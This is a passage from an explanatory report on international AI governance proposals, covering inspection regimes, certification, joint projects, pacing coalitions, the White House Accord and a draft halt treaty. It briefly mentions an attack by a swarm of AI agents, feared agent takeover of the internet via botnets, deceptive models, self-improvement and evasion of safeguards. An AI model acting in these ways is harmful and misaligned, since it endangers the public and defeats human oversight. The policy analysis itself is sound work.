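The International Atomic Energy Agency has little power to punish states, so its main means of enforcement is referral to the UN Security Council. Its Board of Governors decides whether to refer a case, and has treated cases differently. In 1992 a new Romanian government disclosed that its predecessor had failed to declare work on a small amount of plutonium, and the Board reported this to the Council only for information. Inspectors also found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration, and in 1993 the country refused them access to two sites. The Board referred North Korea to the Council, but it went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

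This route would work even less well for AI, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can both veto the Council's decisions.

### What Iraq hid

For the first two decades of inspections under the NPT, the agency concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. Its inspectors did not look for undeclared work in Iraq, and they discovered the country's secret nuclear weapons programme only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Part of the programme was at a site they had visited regularly.

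Member states first confirmed that existing agreements allowed the agency to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 the Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can choose to accept. A state with a protocol provides information about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. They can also take samples at undeclared locations to look for traces of secret work.

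By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force. UNIDIR counts eight states whose breaches came before the Board, and none had a protocol in force at the time. This is encouraging but does not prove that protocols deter cheating, because a state with something to hide has more reason to refuse one. The agency still depends on governments' intelligence services to find most secret sites.

An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could repeat the mistake made in Iraq, because a developer could pass every inspection while training its most dangerous model at an undeclared site. Inspectors would need a way to find out about undeclared sites and the right to ask about them.

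### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators meet them. National regulators would deal with the companies. This would keep foreign inspectors out of most companies, which should reassure governments that fear losing their developers' secrets.

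The members would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. After some lead time, a country might have to enforce the bans to keep its own certificate.

Suppose a middle-sized country called Arvania has one ambitious AI developer and no safety rules. Its government declines to join because it hopes light regulation will attract business. Two years later, member countries ban the developer from selling them access to its model. They also ban cars from Arvania's largest carmaker, which uses the model in its driver-assistance software. Chip deliveries also stop, so the developer can't expand its data centre. One member would still like to buy the cheap cars, but doing so would put its own certificate at risk.

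Whether Arvania gives in depends largely on how much of its exports members buy. Suppose it exports goods worth $100 billion a year, 30% of which contain the developer's AI, and members buy 60% of these. The bans threaten $18 billion of sales, while following the safety rules would cost its companies $2 billion. If members bought only 5%, the bans would threaten $1.5 billion and Arvania might stay out. Arvania could also weaken the pressure by finding other buyers for some of the goods.

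If Arvania decides to join, it passes a law, sets up a regulator and invites the organisation to assess both. If Arvania lacks specialists, the organisation could monitor its companies for it. Trade resumes once Arvania has a certificate.

Sanctions are often weak because each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. This design addresses that problem by also targeting any country that refuses to enforce the bans. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group of countries could start and admit others later, though judging by the Arvanian figures, such a group would exert much less pressure.

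The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer examining a car cannot tell whether an engineer used a banned model to design its brakes, and copied model weights do not pass through customs. The proposal also leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer.

Trade pressure would probably work better on countries like Arvania than on the leading AI powers. Cutting off the United States would deprive members of many of the best models, and China has a huge home market. Certification might stop a developer from moving to a country with no rules, but it couldn't by itself make the United States and China accept limits.

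### Lessons from aviation and banking

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and governments decide whose aircraft may land. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight fell short of the international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until 2023. Such a sanction is easy to enforce because an airline cannot serve a country without landing there.

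The control of money laundering is a closer comparison, because money, like AI services, can move between countries electronically. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about 40 members, including the United States and China, reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then check transactions with the listed countries more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the task force adopt its standards because they believe doing so is in their own interest.

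The task force includes rival countries, which suggests that rivals can accept reviews of their laws. But a country can pass a good law and hardly enforce it. An AI certifier would have to look at what the national regulator does, for instance by asking which models it examined in the past year and what it made the developers change.

### What exists now

The closest thing to an international inspectorate is a network of national bodies that test AI models. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the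 United States. China is not a member.

Members completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026. They have also run joint tests to find out how much differences in method changed the results, beginning in 2024 with a pilot on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Inspectors from different countries would need this kind of groundwork, because a common limit is of little use if two laboratories get different scores from the same model.

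However, the network cannot order a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the network's British member cannot either. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it depends on developers' goodwill. More governments are still joining in. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, though *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its scope as unsettled.

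Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes turning the network into an international agency in stages. The institutes would test frontier models and develop their network, then agree on safeguards through AI summits, monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries that followed the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the process may take years or decades. The network is still testing and comparing methods.

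National laws also differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the general-purpose AI that their rules cover. Fifteen of them use a written description or the kind of content a system produces, while only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model together with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore be covered by one country's rules but not by another's. A certifier could accept different laws that achieve the same result, but it would first have to decide which models every country must cover.

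The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires parties to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty states and the European Union have signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China.

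The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the legal journal eucrim. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the database lists no other ratification. At least four states still have to ratify, and at least three of them must be Council of Europe members because the European Union is not one.

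Even once in force, the convention would do little to restrain frontier developers. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has committed to applying the obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention does not create an inspectorate or limit how capable a model may be.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress how different the two technologies are.

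Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Belfield argues that the supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear goods, because many steps in making chips involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Model weights are a bigger problem because, unlike a bomb, they can be copied. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a thief with a copy of the weights may need relatively few chips. Controls on chips are therefore most effective before a developer finishes training, and become much weaker once the weights leak.

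Critics also object that governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. This seems a smaller obstacle, because safeguards agreements already require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The NPT's exemption for its leading powers is harder to adapt. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily, and an AI agency that treated the leaders in AI the same way would miss most of the models it was meant to check.

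AI also lacks a stable threshold like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which does not fall each year. Regulators often use training compute as a rough guide to danger, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. However, Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million four years from now.

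The largest training runs are also growing, and Belfield cites a projection that they could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 2,000 times the common threshold. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with these runs, they will miss cheaper models with abilities that once worried them, while lowering it to catch those models would leave them with many more developers to inspect. An agency would have to revise the threshold often, which it could not do if every change needed a new treaty. Members could instead let a technical committee adjust it within limits set in advance.

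Hatz also reports that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Because of the evidence dilemma, waiting for a similar shock before setting up an agency would be risky.

Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because people can learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI, or that failed at the time. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

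### One agency or several?

Since no existing institution is a good template, some researchers expect what Hatz calls a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare this with a single organisation. A single organisation would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but it could be slow and hard to reform, and it might have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

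Recent events give some support to having several bodies. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel but belongs to the network of testing institutes. China is outside that network but supported the panel and has set up its own organisation. If there were only one body, one of the two countries might have stayed out altogether. Separate bodies can also work at different speeds, so institutes can publish a testing guide while diplomats are still negotiating a treaty.

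Supporters of common rules reply that overlapping bodies leave gaps. A government can choose the forum with the weakest rules and still claim to be cooperating. A small country cannot send specialists to every meeting. Each body may also assume that another is handling a hard problem, such as companies using powerful models internally before release.

How much these gaps matter depends on the harm. If two countries have different rules on labelling AI-generated pictures, some people will be misled, but governments can fix the rules later. If a model could cause irreversible harm, one unmonitored developer may be enough to cause it. This favours one set of minimum rules and one inspectorate for the few developers working near the danger level, with separate bodies for science, research and help for poorer countries.

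Even this narrower agency could be badly designed, and Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. The founding states could reduce that risk by making the agency's powers expire after, say, five years unless members renew them. But members would then have to bargain again at every renewal, and a country that had fallen behind or pulled ahead could use the occasion to leave.

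## Proposal: a joint project or a leading coalition

An inspectorate's job is easier if only a few developers work near the danger level. Some researchers would reduce that number by having several countries build the most capable systems together. Others, including Amodei, want companies in democratic countries to stay ahead and use their lead to proceed more carefully.

### The CERN model

The usual example of a joint project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, when large accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them, and it now has 25 member states. Each has one vote on the governing Council, but contributions depend on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has as many votes as Estonia. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

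Ho and colleagues saw two difficulties with their CERN-like AI Safety Project. Companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they would be more useful.

A project that built frontier models would need far more money than CERN, whose budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year. In September OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), roughly twenty times CERN's annual budget. The project would also have to move much faster. CERN's Council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008.

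CERN's openness would be dangerous in a frontier AI project, because nobody can recall published model weights. CERN's members have little reason to cheat, since a collider gives its owner no obvious military or commercial advantage. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Political conflict would probably strain a project with military value much more.

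### A consortium with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure, safety-focused project that would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively, share the benefits and ban all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays.

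The monopoly would remove the pressure to race. If the consortium's researchers found signs of deception in a model, they could spend a year studying them without worrying that a competitor would release first. But this depends on an effective ban, and the paper leaves aside whether states would agree to one and what rules they would need to enforce it. If a secret developer evaded the ban, the consortium might take its time without knowing it had a rival.

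A monopoly would also end the competition in which companies with different methods can discover one another's mistakes, and a single laboratory might build every advanced system on the same wrong assumption. Whoever controlled the consortium would hold power that others might never be able to take back.

### Intelsat, where votes followed investment

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so a commercial precedent may be more useful than a scientific one. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global system of communications satellites. The United States led its creation in 1964, when the country was well ahead of its allies in satellite technology.

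Members invested in the system and received votes in proportion. The United States began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed votes equal to the largest member's share plus at least 12.5% of the total, so the United States had to persuade some of its partners, who could decide nothing important without it. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and prevented any member from casting more than 40% of the votes on the board.

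Members also earned a return on their investment, and countries that had not joined could use the satellites too. Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

The 1964 voting rule would need changes for AI. If a joint project required 73.5% of the votes for any important decision, the United States, with 61%, could not release a model by itself, but it could block a decision to stop a dangerous training run. The founders could instead require a large majority to start a run or release a model, and let a much smaller group order a halt. A member that wanted to protect its own companies might abuse that power, so the halt could expire after a few weeks unless more members supported it.

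America's partners may also have less leverage over AI than they had over satellites. A satellite link across the Atlantic needs a ground station at each end, so the United States could not offer a global service alone. But an American company can train a model and use it at home. The partners' best source of leverage over AI is the chip supply chain, because the most advanced chips depend on companies in countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan.

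The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. In 1984 the United States decided to allow private competitors to Intelsat, which it had created, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. A joint AI project could lose its monopoly in the same way if its most powerful member came to prefer competition.

### Does a shared project end the race?

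A joint project's effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether it replaces existing competitors or adds another. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with the numbers used earlier, merging three teams into two makes a disaster less likely, and adding a third team to a race between two makes it more likely.

The phrase "CERN for AI" can describe either kind of project. In February 2025, the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories" to a CERN for AI and presented them as a way for European scientists and companies to develop the most advanced models. The plan may help Europe's economy and reduce its dependence on American suppliers, but it adds competitors at the frontier.

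A project that absorbed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would end the race among them. China would then face a single rival with the three companies' combined researchers and chips, and might respond by merging its own developers. That would leave two teams. Fewer teams are better in the model, but these two might be more hostile to each other.

A project that included both the United States and China would address the most dangerous rivalry. But it would require each country to show the other its best methods, and a member that later left would take that knowledge with it. Neither government would have much reason to join unless it could check that the other had closed its own frontier projects. A joint project would therefore need inspection almost as much as a system of common rules would.

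### Amodei's plan for a coalition

Amodei's plan of September 2026 would leave the companies separate but have them slow down together. One reason for the plan was the attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The plan has three steps, which could overlap:

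1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
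3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company can announce that it waited two months before using a new model for research, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its engineers actually waited. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety.

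In November Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing the frontier. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The outline includes government power to block risky training and the wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei also calls for the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

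Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. But Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A wait that applies to every company tends to preserve their current order, which benefits the leader. It would also prevent the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead, so Sacks's criticism does not settle whether the rule is good. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may push for legislation, though the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

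Support for pacing also comes from within the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown, because governments could develop the tools before deciding whether to use them. The letter does not indicate how many of the signatories' colleagues disagree.

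The plan's main weakness is that pacing uses up the lead that makes it possible. Suppose the coalition is nine months ahead and waits 90 days before using each new model to build the next. After three waits the lead is gone, unless the rival also waits or the coalition extends its lead in some other way. Export controls are supposed to help extend it. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in compute because of their own innovation and US controls.

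### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen a much lighter arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord expects of each company:

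- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The signatories also helped shape the terms. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

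The accord creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The accord originally had no deadlines either. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

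Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. A company could meet the December deadline in full by hiring an auditor to examine one narrow question. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord is still useful as a public baseline, because six competitors have accepted the same four layers and Congress could later make them compulsory. It is not yet a form of pacing, because none of the layers limits how fast a company may advance and all the signatories are American.

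### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a rival would let one state build a decisive lead. A government that expected its rival to gain control of superintelligence would have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

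The threats would escalate in stages. A state might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these stages clear to one another and to build large data centres away from cities. If deterrence worked, it would slow the most dangerous projects without requiring rivals to trust each other, and might make inspections look attractive by comparison.

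*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, questions whether AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for the comparison to hold. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared event, while people still disagreed about how close it was. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states will find it hard to observe one another's progress reliably. Better training methods, unlike new data centres, do not show up in satellite photographs.

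Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a government assesses 100 of a rival's projects, only five of which are real bids for superintelligence, and each assessment has a 90% chance of being right. On average, it will correctly identify 4.5 of the five real bids but also raise 9.5 false alarms about the other 95. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false, and acting on one could mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

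Sabotage might also fail. A developer with copies of its model weights in several places could resume work after losing a data centre. The threat of sabotage is most credible against large, visible projects, so it could lead developers to hide their most dangerous work.

### Does a coalition's lead provoke the rival?

China wanted to lead in AI before any coalition tried to hold it back. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sweeping controls that the United States imposed on advanced chips in 2022 seem to have changed how China competes. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese laboratories, short of computing power and capital, have concentrated on making their models more efficient. Further gains in efficiency would make a lead in compute less of an advantage.

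The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among US policymakers, that whoever reaches AGI first wins. This belief corresponds to high enmity (e) in the race model. If everyone knows every team's capability, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
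|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Doubling the lead makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same, but the benefit disappears if the way the coalition gains its lead also doubles enmity. A coalition would therefore do better to slow its rival without convincing the rival that defeat would be intolerable. Controls on a narrow range of chips, together with a credible offer to share medical advances, might do this better than talk of dominance. The model cannot show how much enmity any particular policy creates, and nobody has measured it.

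Amodei expects a leader to also have a good influence by showing that responsible practices are possible. He gives the example of job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down why, after which those companies become interested in the practice. But he also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The good influence is likely to be weaker between rival states, since few engineers or customers can move freely between them.

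### China and the states outside both camps

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development, and Beijing would probably see Amodei's coalition as such a group. It also calls for AI to remain under human control, which gives the two sides some common ground. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and pacing at their September talks.

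In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries agreed to establish it. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters and gave it three broad aims: cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and better alignment of rules and standards. These aims suit governments that fear being left behind. They also serve China, which is subject to chip controls and so gains from a norm of equal access. None of the aims involves inspecting frontier developers or limiting what they build.

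Many other governments do not want an American-led coalition or a Chinese-led alternative to replace the United Nations. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include India and Brazil as well as China, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to get more help. In the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund to pay for computing infrastructure, companies and skills, without which promised access to AI would be of little use to them.

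The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that the states most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks should play a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. It would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition.

A joint project would not automatically give these states much influence. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, the smallest investment share was 0.05%, so 100 members with that share would have held 5% between them. The founders of an AI project could reserve more votes for poorer countries, but the governments paying for it would then have less control and perhaps less reason to join.

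## Proposal: a treaty that halts development until it is safe

A joint project or a careful coalition can build superintelligence safely only if somebody in it knows how. Some researchers think nobody does, and want governments to stop frontier development until that changes.

### Why inspection might not be enough

An inspector at a laboratory training a superintelligence would have no equivalent of the building codes that engineers have refined over generations. The company might run every test it had promised and still produce a system that nobody could control, because no one knows which tests would reveal the problem.

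In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue that regulators and standards bodies know no more than developers do about aligning a superintelligence. Developers have not even solved easier problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards with prompts. If alignment has to work on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky argues, inspectors might be able to record a failure but not prevent it.

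The argument for a halt doesn't require certainty that AI will cause human extinction. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the 10% is an opinion rather than a measured risk, and Scher and colleagues don't fully defend their claim that alignment research is too far behind. Anyone who expects developers to solve alignment in time has much less reason to accept a halt.

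Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of that system as well as the training of new ones. They also want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

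### The parties and the ceilings

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI version is far more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body would run the system day to day, subject to a veto by either country, and other states would join later.

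The parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that before training, the working limits count operations instead:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations is banned.
- Further training of an existing model is banned above 10²³ operations.
- Any permitted run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first review the code, the data and the planned compute.
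- Smaller runs need no permission.

The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The treaty's main limit on training is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that regulators often use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

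The draft measures hardware in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them therefore perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶, and reach 10²² operations in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same assumption gives the other times:

| Number of H100 chips | Time to 10²² (monitored) | Time to 10²³ (limit for existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ (limit for new models) |
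|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Someone with that many chips would need two years to complete one banned training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in under three hours, so an inspector who arrived the next day would be too late to stop it. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at every large site.

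Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, since the draft's appendix estimates that countries could register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but would need until the second year for clusters of 16.

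### Research, violations and the end of the halt

The agreement would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improving AI chips, and spreading training across many small sites. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Governments would penalise violators, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

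If one country suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a country that never signed. The attacking party has to explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

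This procedure is weakest where it matters most, between China and the United States, the two leading powers. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. The other could still use force, because the council reviews such actions only afterwards. Between them, the treaty would therefore rest on much the same threat of sabotage as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and on a promise not to retaliate, which a nuclear-armed state might well break.

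A country can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it has to surrender or disable its large clusters first. Other countries may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

The treaty has no end date, and its articles set no conditions for lifting the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest it could end once alignment researchers have years of success behind them, there is agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence, misuse is strongly controlled, and a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to build superintelligence. The halt might then lead to something like the joint projects that others want now. But researchers would have to earn that record mostly on systems below the treaty's ceiling, and methods that work on weak systems may fail on dangerous ones. The halt could last indefinitely for lack of convincing evidence, or be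 lifted because of misleading evidence.

In its *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, MIRI imagines governments working up to it in stages. The United States and China would first pledge not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and announce large training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed in September resembles one of these early steps.

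### The superintelligence statement and the red lines campaign

The Future of Life Institute's much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* has drawn far more public support, with more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute, a US non-profit that also organised the 2023 pause letter, launched the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

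*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They may not all want the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A signature is therefore weak evidence of support for a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. The MIRI draft also lacks the call's condition about public support, since two governments would decide when the halt ends.

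In a US poll that the institute published with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because people who don't support the status quo can want more regulation without opposing the race, or have no opinion.

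The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to ban particular uses and behaviours of AI rather than halt development. It asks them to agree on the bans, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, passing off a chatbot as a person, and releasing uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

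More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include Bengio and Ressa, who chair the UN's scientific panel; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line and leaves that choice to negotiators, which may make it easier to attract people from competing companies and countries. Negotiators have made little progress. On autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, governments have agreed only to keep talking, and the deadline is weeks away.

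### Better algorithms and the models that already exist

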